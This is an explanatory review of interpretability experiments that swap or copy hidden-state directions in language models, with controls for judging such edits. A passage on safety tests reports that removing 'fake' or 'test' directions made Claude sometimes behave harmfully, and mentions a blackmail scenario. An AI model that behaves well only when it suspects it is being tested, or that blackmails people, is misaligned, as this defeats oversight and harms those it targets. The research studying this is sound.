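To test images, they gave a picture with two colours to Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text. At a chosen layer and every layer above it, they replaced the states of all the patches of one colour with the unembedding row of a new colour minus that of the old one. They then asked the model which two colours were in the picture. They counted a success only if the model named both the new colour and the one they had left alone, so an edit that simply made the model answer "green" every time would have failed. With the best starting layer, the edit succeeded in more than 80 per cent of 48 cases.

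Wu and colleagues overwrote the entire state and kept it fixed up to the top of the model. In the GLM-5.2 experiments, pushes along unembedding directions failed to turn a dog into a cat, but they were only a fifth of the state's length, so the two results may not conflict. Wu and colleagues' test was also easy, because the answer included the inserted word. They tried questions that needed more reasoning, such as which country's flag has the two colours, but Chameleon couldn't answer them even without an edit.

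The test with sounds did require the model to use the new word. SALMONN, a model for audio and text, received 1,000 animal sounds and was asked whether each animal was a mammal. At layer 13, the intervention added the unembedding row for another animal's name and subtracted the row for the correct name. Adding a non-mammal's name lowered the probability of "yes", and adding a mammal's name raised it. The effects were modest, at most about 15 percentage points.

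Wu and colleagues' evidence from other languages is weaker. They tried to make Llama-3 continue Spanish and Chinese texts more positively or negatively by adding the hidden state of "Good" minus that of "Bad", or the reverse. On Spanish texts, steering towards positive sentiment with the English words raised the average sentiment score from 0.143 to 0.159, and the Spanish equivalents raised it to 0.175. On Chinese texts, the English words changed it from 0.178 to 0.179, and the Chinese words lowered it to 0.153. They describe steering across languages as consistently successful, but these differences are no larger than the typical variation between random seeds, about 0.03.

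### Copying a concept from one language to another

Copying a state doesn't require a direction, so it is useful for words that a lens can't detect. The method dates back to work by Meng and others in 2022, and two projects extended it in 2024. In Patchscopes, Ghandeharioun and others copied a state into a different prompt, chosen so that the model's continuation would reveal what the state contained. In back-patching, Biran and others copied a state from a higher layer to a lower layer of the same prompt, so that the layers in between could use information the model had computed later. If the model then correctly answers a two-step question that it had got wrong, it had probably completed the first step too late for the layers that carry out the second. Gemma's errors on the two-step questions could have the same cause, since it often stopped halfway and answered "Florida" for Tampa.

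In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied states between prompts to test whether a model represents a word's meaning separately from its language. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. In one experiment, the source prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's state from the source to the target, one layer at a time.

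| Layer of the copy | Answer to the target prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without the copy |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

At the last token, the model therefore determines the output language several layers before it adds the meaning. In the middle range of layers, the copied state already contained "answer in Italian" but not yet "book", so the model used "lemon" from its own prompt.

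In this experiment, copying activations at the last token didn't produce "book" in Chinese at any layer. Dumas and colleagues got that answer by copying at the word being translated instead, at a chosen layer and all the layers above it. Starting at any layer from 0 to 15 made the model answer with the Chinese word for "book". Starting later didn't work, because by then information had stopped moving from that word to the last token. This handoff, about halfway up the model, is the same kind as in Gemma.

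The result fits two accounts. The model may represent the meaning of "book" separately from the language, or it may represent the German word as a whole and be able to translate it into Chinese. To tell these apart, the researchers averaged the states for the same concept from five prompts with different input and output languages, and copied the average into the target prompt. If each state were tied to its own language, the average should be a mixture that the model can't translate. If the states share a part that represents the meaning, averaging should preserve that part.

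The model translated better from a state averaged over prompts in different languages than from a single prompt's state. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the variety of languages seems to matter. The same improvement appeared in several other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Aya 23.

Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so one of the five states came from the word the model had to produce. This could account for some of the improvement.

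In an experiment less open to this objection, Dumas and colleagues copied averaged states into a prompt that asked for a definition. For definitions in English, none of the source prompts translated from or into English. They used a separate model to score how close each definition was in meaning to dictionary definitions. Definitions written from averaged states scored about as well as, or slightly better than, those the model wrote when given the word normally. All the concepts were simple things that can be drawn, so the results may not extend to abstract words or to words that exist in only one language.

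These experiments help explain the failed translation swaps in Gemma. A word's state can contain a meaning that later layers can translate, even when a single J-lens direction doesn't capture it.

Copying doesn't always work either. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tested it with two-step problems on a 9-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. In one problem, the first step gave 2 and the second step added 3. In another, the first step gave 12. If the state at some token held the first step's result, copying that state from the problem that gave 12 into the one that gave 2 should have made the model answer 12 + 3 = 15. The researchers tried 16 pairs of problems, with eight layers and three tokens for each pair, and none of the 384 copies gave the combined answer.

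This case may differ from France and Japan because a country's name is an obvious place for the model to collect information about the country, while the result of a calculation has no such place. The model might spread the result over several tokens or recompute it when needed, and replacing one token's state would then change nothing. Number words were also the category in which none of the 48 swaps on Claude succeeded.

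## What else could explain a successful replacement?

Swapping spider for ant changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6", which suggests that its later layers looked up how many legs an ant has. But the ant direction might already have contained some "6". The edit might also have triggered a computation that the model doesn't normally perform, or any disturbance of the same size might have worked as well. In longer answers, an edit might change only which words the model writes.

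### Did the new direction already contain the answer?

Word directions overlap, so inserting one concept can insert part of an answer along with it. Suppose the spider direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for "8", the ant direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for "6", and all other pairs are perpendicular. A state with 10 units of spider then scores 3 on "8" and 0 on "6" before the model has retrieved the number of legs. Replacing spider with ant changes these scores to 0 and 3, and this alone might make the model answer "6".

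In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers directly, "8" for "6", over different ranges of layers. In the example, the direct swap exchanges the same 3 and 0, so if the overlap were responsible, both swaps should start to take effect at the same depth. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This fits the model using "spider" first and arriving at "8" later.

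Neel Nanda discussed a subtler version in his review of these experiments. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might represent a general Frenchness, so that France is Frenchness plus "is a country" and Paris is Frenchness plus "is a capital". It could then get Frenchness from "champagne" and, in parallel, "is a capital" from the question, and add the two to get Paris. Swapping France for Japan would replace the Frenchness and give Tokyo, even though the model never used France to work out the capital.

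Nanda thinks this is unlikely. If it were right, swapping Paris for Tokyo would replace the same Frenchness and should work about as well as swapping the countries, but in Sonnet's middle layers swapping the intermediate concept was much more effective. However, the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he looked at in Qwen 3.6 27B. The median of 17 per cent comes only from successful trials on Sonnet, so it can't settle the matter for every question or model.

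The swaps on Gemma-3-4B-it are evidence against both versions. Replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" produced "Sacramento", but the same replacement at "is" produced only "California". If the California direction contained enough of Sacramento to determine the answer, or only needed "is a capital" added to it, the swap at "is" should have produced "Sacramento" too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because J-lens directions change from layer to layer and the two swaps took effect at different layers.

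The objection is weaker where the intermediate concept has no fixed link to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with one letter. At the final full stop, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" on the happy prompt and "switch" on the sad one, although the prompt mentioned both strategies. Swapping the two changed the answer from A to B on the happy prompt and from B to A on the sad one. "Switch" means B only because the last choice was A, so there is little reason to expect its direction to overlap with B's. A history ending in B would be a better test, since "switch" would then have to produce A.

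Arithmetic also has no equivalent of Frenchness. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens ranked 21 first about 71 per cent of the way through Claude Opus 4.5's layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the numbers affected the output at these depths.

### Did the edit open a pathway that the model doesn't normally use?

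Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that normally does nothing. They studied copies along a single direction v of length 1, which take the amount of v from another prompt's state and leave the rest alone:

h′ = h + (v · h_other − v · h) v

Their toy network turns a number x into the state (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which is just x. An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). These are the results of copying from the second run into the first:

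| What is copied | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The third row looks like a success, but the direction combines a number that never affects the output with one that is always 0. The inputs differ in the first number, and the edit turns half of that difference into a change in the second, which changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first number disconnected and the second dormant.

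They found a real case in the small version of GPT-2. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off just as John is giving something to someone, the model continues with "Mary". They trained a direction so that copying the model's activity along it from a sentence with the first two names in the other order would make the model prefer "John". The table shows the percentage by which each copy reduced the gap between the two names' logits, so at 100 per cent the two logits are equal.

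| What they copied | Feedforward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |

Replacing a single direction in the feedforward network had a larger effect than replacing the network's whole activation, and most of that effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. The network has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues could still find an effective direction after replacing the network's weights with random ones, which suggests that such directions exist regardless of what the model has learned.

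The three figures are much closer in the residual stream. Every update to a token goes through the stream, so no earlier part of the model can bypass an edit there. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the stream, where all the word swaps take place.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They point out that removing the disconnected part also spoils the good direction in the toy network. That direction, (0, 0, 1) for the third number, is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along only (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

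That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 again. But rescaling also restores the output to 5 for the suspicious direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its coordinates makes the suspicious direction the normal one, but they argue that the distinction is meaningful in real models, whose parts have different functions.

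Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the direction in the feedforward network changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model contribute to the choice of name, so a part that closes half the gap is important even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also reasonably criticise another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. But neither criticism explains why one direction should have a larger effect than the whole feedforward network.

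Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how that happens in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state. If copying the whole state changes the gap by 10 and copying one direction changes it by 30, copying the rest must change it by −20. Training that rewards ever larger effects will find such directions. On a movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one trained direction in the final state moved the answer about three times as far as copying the entire state. Training the direction instead to match the whole state's effect removed most of the excess.

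They recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole state at the same place next to every trained edit. If copying the whole state has no effect, a successful edit there isn't evidence that the model uses that place. This comparison measures only the size of an effect, so it can miss a wrong direction. In the toy network, for example, the suspicious direction and the whole state both give 5.

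The Gemma swaps do well by this standard. The J-lens directions come from ordinary text, not from training on the expected answers. On the fact questions, copying the whole state worked about as well as the swap or better, so the swap had no excess effect to explain.

A swap may still create a state that no text would produce, such as one at "Dallas" that contains both Dallas and California. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of edit, including simple differences of averages, take states outside their normal range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but harmful if it activates hidden pathways, and a right answer doesn't show which happened. Stronger edits are riskier, so this matters more for the Gemma swaps at strength 4 than for the small ones at strength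 2.

### Would any disturbance of that size do?

Random edits of the same size almost never produced the expected answer in Gemma, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the successful swaps. But this control is easy to pass, because a random direction barely overlaps with any direction the model uses, and later layers may hardly respond to it. Inserting or removing a real but irrelevant word is a harder test. Swaps partly serve as this test, because they succeed only if the answer matches the new word. A model that was merely disrupted wouldn't answer "Sacramento" for California and give the right capital for each of the other states.

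Wrong words are also a useful control for readings. Zahedi and colleagues report that a wrong state never entered the top five of either lens at "Dallas", but did so at the last token, "is", for up to 16 per cent of questions, depending on the layer. Some readings of "Texas" at "is" might therefore reflect only that the model is representing states in general.

One random edit isn't enough for a comparison, because the effects of random edits vary. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes removing attention heads from DistilGPT2. Across 1,000 random choices of heads, the average effect was 0.08, with a reported interval of about −0.03 to 0.23. Choosing random heads from the same layers as the heads under study narrowed the interval to between −0.02 and 0.13. The heads under study had a larger effect than nearly all the random choices, which is much better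 evidence than exceeding just one.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) adds some controls for copying states. Copying a state into its own run should change nothing, and if it does, the code is faulty. Copying a state into a place that no later computation reads should also change nothing. Copying a state from a prompt that differs only in irrelevant facts should not change the answer.

Trying many layers and reporting the best one can also inflate a result. Suppose an edit has a true success rate of 10 per cent at each of 34 layers, and a researcher tests 40 pairs of words at each. If the results at different layers were independent, the best layer would typically show a rate of about 20 per cent by luck. To check for this, Zahedi and colleagues chose the best layer on a random half of their pairs and scored it on the other half. Over 20 such splits, the success rates changed by at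 most 5 percentage points, so luck can't account for a rate of 73 per cent.

### Did the edit change the reasoning or only the wording?

Making a model say a new word is much easier than making it reason with one. Wang and Reid repeated Anthropic's experiments on three other models. When one of these models only had to name an example of a category, swaps brought the new word into its top five predictions in 98 per cent of trials. On two-step questions, swaps in the same model produced the right new answer only 6 per cent of the time, but the model answered just 28 per cent of these questions correctly without a swap.

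In long answers, it is harder to separate an edit's effect on the model's reasoning from its effect on what the model writes, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", whose presence suggested that Claude recognised the situation as a test. Claude then sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it hadn't shown before. Nanda objects that the edit may only have stopped Claude from writing that the situation looked like a test. Without that sentence, the rest of the answer could turn out differently, even if the edit had no other effect on Claude's reasoning.

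Nanda still expects part of the effect to be real. In the blackmail scenario, the unedited model never blackmailed anyone, even in answers that didn't mention a test, so leaving out that sentence wasn't enough to cause blackmail. To measure how much the wording matters, one could block those words from the model's output without editing its hidden states. One could also give the edited and unedited models the same partly written answer and compare only their next words.

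Two-step questions mostly avoid this problem because researchers score the first word of the answer. The rhyme experiment is also less vulnerable to it because the swap changed a word that came before the rhyme.

### What a convincing replacement experiment includes

- The right answer follows from the new concept but is a different word, and the unedited model can answer both the old and the new question.
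- Swapping the intermediate concept works at layers where swapping the answer doesn't yet work, and the researchers check this for individual questions as well as on average.
- The edit is in the residual stream, and the researchers report the effect of copying the whole state at the same place.
- Many random directions and some real but irrelevant words, inserted in equal amounts, don't produce the same answer.
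- The researchers choose the layer and strength on one set of questions and score the edit on another.
- They score the first word after a fixed text or, for long answers, compare the edit with a simple ban on writing the same words.

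## Which part of a concept's state do later layers use, and for which tasks?

When a swap changes a model's answer, most of the hidden state stays unchanged. In Gemma-3-4B-it, successful swaps of one country for another moved the state by only 1 to 5 per cent of its length. The rest of the state still contained information about France, and changing it might have worked as well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this by splitting a concept's vector into a part made of word directions and a remainder, and swapping each separately.

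### Splitting a concept's vector

The vector has to be computed without the lens, because a vector made of J-lens directions would have no remainder. Gurnee and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, took the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts.

Splitting this vector takes some care, because there are more words than dimensions. Suppose each state has two numbers, and the word directions are (1, 0) for Texas, (0, 1) for Nevada and (0.6, 0.8) for California. The state (3, 4) is 3 times the Texas direction plus 4 times the Nevada direction, but it is also 5 times the California direction. With enough words, in positive and negative amounts, we can write any state as a mixture of word directions with nothing left over.

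Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of words and allow only positive amounts. With a limit of one word, the best match for the state (4, 3) is 4.8 times the California direction, or (2.88, 3.84), which leaves a remainder of (1.12, −0.84). This word part has length 4.8 and the whole state has length 5, so the word part accounts for 4.8² / 5² = 92 per cent of the variance.

On Sonnet, with up to 16 words allowed per concept, the word part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's squared length, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

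### Naming a chosen item

They then repeated the experiment in which Sonnet thinks of an item from a category such as sports and names it. A swap counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five predictions.

| What they swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions of the two words | 88% |
| Word parts of the two concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders | 5% |

The result was similar when they added a concept to the user's message and asked the model what it noticed. The word part made the model report the concept nearly as often as the J-lens direction did. The remainder rarely did, even when they made it several times stronger. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes representations like the remainder as "less reportable".

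This comparison favours the word part in two ways. First, Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the edits to the same length, although in the original vectors the remainder is nearly four times as long as the word part. The experiment therefore compares the two parts per unit of length, not in their natural amounts. Second, the model only had to say the word, which J-lens directions promote by definition.

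### Two-step questions, with the word coordinates held fixed

Two-step questions are a better test of reasoning, and Gurnee and colleagues computed new vectors for them. To get the vector for an intermediate concept such as China, they averaged the states from prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts. The word part could now include 25 words and typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. They tested 90 questions and counted a success only if the answer that fitted the new concept ranked first.

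| What they swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions of the two words | 60% |
| Word parts | 61% |
| Remainders | 28% |
| Remainders, with the word coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The word part did as well as the words' own J-lens directions, even though it left out most of the vector. But the remainder also changed the answer in more than a quarter of cases. Later layers either use the remainder directly or turn it into word directions first.

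To find out which, Gurnee and colleagues ran the unedited model and recorded the state's coordinates along the relevant word directions at every token and layer. They then swapped the remainder and kept resetting those coordinates to the recorded values.

In a hypothetical model, layer 10 stores China in the remainder, layer 11 copies it to the "China" word direction, and layer 12 looks up the capital. If layer 12 reads the word direction, replacing China with France in the remainder changes the answer only if layer 11 can copy the change to the word directions. Holding the word coordinates fixed prevents this, so the answer stays "Beijing". If layer 12 reads the remainder directly, the answer becomes "Paris" even when the word coordinates are held fixed.

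On Sonnet, the success rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect seems to go through the word directions. In the naming experiment, the remainder's small effect disappeared.

However, holding the word coordinates fixed also keeps the old concept in the state. Later layers then receive China from the word directions and France from the remainder, and they usually follow China. Swapping only the word part creates the opposite conflict, and the model followed the word part in 61 per cent of cases. So later layers tend to follow the word part when the two disagree, but we can't infer from this how they would use the remainder alone. One could test that by removing the old concept's word coordinates instead of holding them fixed.

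### Why such a small part has such a large effect

Later layers respond to word directions much more strongly than to most others. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of equal length into the next layer's feedforward network and measured the length of its output. In the middle layers, J-lens directions produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did. The directions that individual neurons in the previous layer write to produced outputs no longer than random directions did.

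We should expect some of this, because the J-lens picks out directions with a large effect on the output. The test also feeds in one direction at a time, whereas a real state contains many at once.

Some attention heads seem to specialise in copying word directions from one token to another. When Gurnee and colleagues turned off the top 1 per cent of such heads, the share of trials in which the model reported an added concept fell from 54 per cent to 9 per cent. Turning off random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. Most next-word prediction apparently doesn't depend on the specialised heads. On ordinary text, turning them off changed the model's top prediction at 5 per cent of tokens, compared with 2 per cent for random heads.

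The remainder may have more to do with what the text is actually like. In one experiment, the model read JavaScript code after an instruction to imagine that it was Python. The instruction raised "python" in the J-lens but hardly moved a linear probe for programming language whose word part the researchers had removed. Real Python code did move that probe. A sentence in the past tense also strongly moved a similar probe for tense, although "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list.

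### Tasks that ignore the swap

If the model can use properties of a text without their word directions, some tasks should be unaffected by a swap. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. They then swapped the J-lens direction of that language for another's. These are the results for a Spanish passage, with Spanish swapped for French:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
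|---|---|---|
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish | Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? (with a French sentence added) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the model named the new language, or answered questions about it, on nearly every trial. The change had little effect on continuing the passage or spotting the foreign sentence. The language's name was about equally readable in all the tasks, so we couldn't have told from a reading alone which tasks used it.

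But the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens. The passage was still in Spanish, and the model could still attend to it. So the model might have continued in Spanish by using the passage's unedited states, including their word directions.

A second experiment avoided this problem by editing every token. The model read text with line breaks at a regular width and had to track each line's length to continue it. The researchers swapped every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties.

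When asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46" without the swap and "65" with it. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F" without the swap and "S" with it, as in "forty" and "sixty". But when the model continued the text, the swap did not move the line break.

In that last task, the J-lens showed no numbers, so the swap had nothing to exchange, and its failure adds little evidence beyond the lens reading. The model still broke the line at about the right place, so it must have represented the length in some form that the swap didn't affect. When answering a question required the number as a word, the model also represented it along the word directions. The results were similar across 11 passages.

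Gurnee and colleagues call tasks like continuing a text automatic, and contrast them with flexible tasks, where what the model has to do with a concept depends on the question. They admit that they can't yet predict which kind a new task will be. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on the word directions, but this risks making the distinction circular.

The same layers can also use a concept for one task and not another. One prompt implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. In one task, the model had to name the country, and in the other, it had to name a different country. Removing the "France" direction between 38 and 54 per cent depth hardly affected the first task, but in the second, the model named France about five times as often. Removing another country's direction had a much smaller effect. The model therefore seems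 to need the word direction at this depth to avoid the obvious answer, but not to give it. Between 75 and 92 per cent depth, removing the direction made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

### Removing many word directions at once

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word directions at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next words, so that the edit wouldn't stop the model from saying its answer. Even when they did this over the widest range of layers, Sonnet did about as well as before at judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding answers in a text, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

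Its accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions. It also fell below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies, simple ciphers, sonnets and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options.

MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, so the need for reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference between them. With a damaged state, choosing from a list of answers may just be easier than producing an answer without one. Judging sentiment may also be easier than writing a sonnet for the same reason.

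The results on school maths problems are easier to interpret. Removing word directions did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the written steps, which they say store intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to store internally. Both conditions used the same problems, so difficulty can't explain the difference, but a longer answer also gives the model more chances to recover from a mistake.

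### Texas at the last token

A concept can also be readable at two tokens while the model uses it at only one of them. In Gemma-3-4B-it, for example, both lenses could read Texas at "is", but when Zahedi and colleagues swapped the state there, the model gave the new capital for at most 8 per cent of US pairs.

Copying the whole hidden state at "is" did change the answer from layer 25 on, so whatever determined the answer was in the part of the state that the swap didn't change. That part could include the word directions for "Austin" and "Dallas", since a swap changes only the two words it exchanges. So what determined the answer isn't necessarily a remainder in Gurnee and colleagues' sense.

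The readings at "is" fit this. On the Dallas question, the J-lens's top word at "is" was "Texas" only at layer 25, then "Dallas" from layer 26 to 30 and "Austin" from layer 31. "Texas" may have appeared as a possible next word rather than as a step towards the capital. That would explain why the swap made the model say "California", and it would fit the model's tendency to stop at the intermediate step on these questions.

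One could test this by taking the difference between the states at "is" in the Oakland and Dallas prompts, splitting it into a word part and a remainder, and adding each part separately to the Dallas state. If the word part alone produced "Sacramento", one could then look for the words responsible.

### Small numbers

All 48 swaps of number words on Claude failed, but Gurnee and colleagues had more success on Sonnet 4.5 with the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", where the answer without a swap is 49. They made their swaps at every token and throughout the upper half of the layers. Their results suggest that whether a swap works depends on where the number comes from.

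| Swap | Answer that would follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Top prediction |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Top prediction |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Top prediction |
| 7 → another number | Depends on the number | More likely, but not the top prediction |
| 4 or 17 → another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |

Inserting 63 gave 133 in one place and 70 in another, so the model must have continued calculating from the new number. The two results would be hard to explain if the direction for 63 already contained part of an answer.

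The numbers that the model had computed were easy to replace, but two of the numbers in the prompt were not. In the 48 failed swaps, the number was also in the prompt. The model may do its first step with the numbers in some other form and use word directions only for the results. But this is only one calculation, and the partial effect of swapping 7 doesn't fully fit this explanation.

### Concepts without a word of their own

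Because the J-lens has directions only for single tokens, it can show "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". A concept that takes four words to express could therefore end up in the remainder, even if the model can easily talk about it. To look for such concepts, Gurnee and colleagues trained two models on Haiku 4.5. One turns a phrase into a direction, and the other proposes phrases whose directions together come as close as possible to a given state. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive, the phrases for one state included "expose his affair and".

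On average, these phrases accounted for 31 per cent of the variance. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 6 to 7 per cent for single words, because it comes from a different model and from states that the researchers had rescaled to even out their variation. But it suggests that some of the variance single words leave unexplained comes from ideas that don't fit into one token. Even phrases may not be enough, because a list of concepts doesn't show how they relate. A state that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be about a spider's eight legs or about eight spiders.

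### Errors in the directions matter more for edits

In his review of these experiments, Neel Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate concepts, but thinks word directions only approximate it. He expects the errors in this approximation to matter more when researchers edit a state than when they read it.

For example, suppose that later layers read Texas along (1, 0), but the lens gives its direction as (0.8, 0.6). A state of (5, 0), which contains 5 units of Texas, still scores 4 along the lens's direction, so "Texas" could easily appear near the top of a reading. But removing the state's component along that direction leaves (1.8, −2.4), which keeps more than a third of the Texas and adds a large unrelated component. The remaining Texas may explain why a model still gives its old answer after the removal, and the unrelated component may explain a strange answer.

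There is some evidence that the J-lens directions differ slightly from the directions the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens directions with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In some middle layers, the feedforward networks amplified the features that the J-lens decoded most sharply even more than they amplified the J-lens directions. The researchers take this as a sign that these features may lie closer to the directions the model uses.

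Better lenses should reduce this error. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some tokens contribute very noisy Jacobians to the J-lens's average. Besides sorting states into groups, their J++-lens changes how the Jacobians are computed and filters out words that appear for no good reason. It shows intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens and still gives one direction per word, so researchers could use it to repeat the split. If the remainder then changed fewer answers than the 28 per cent it changed with the J-lens, part of its earlier effect must have come from errors in the original directions.
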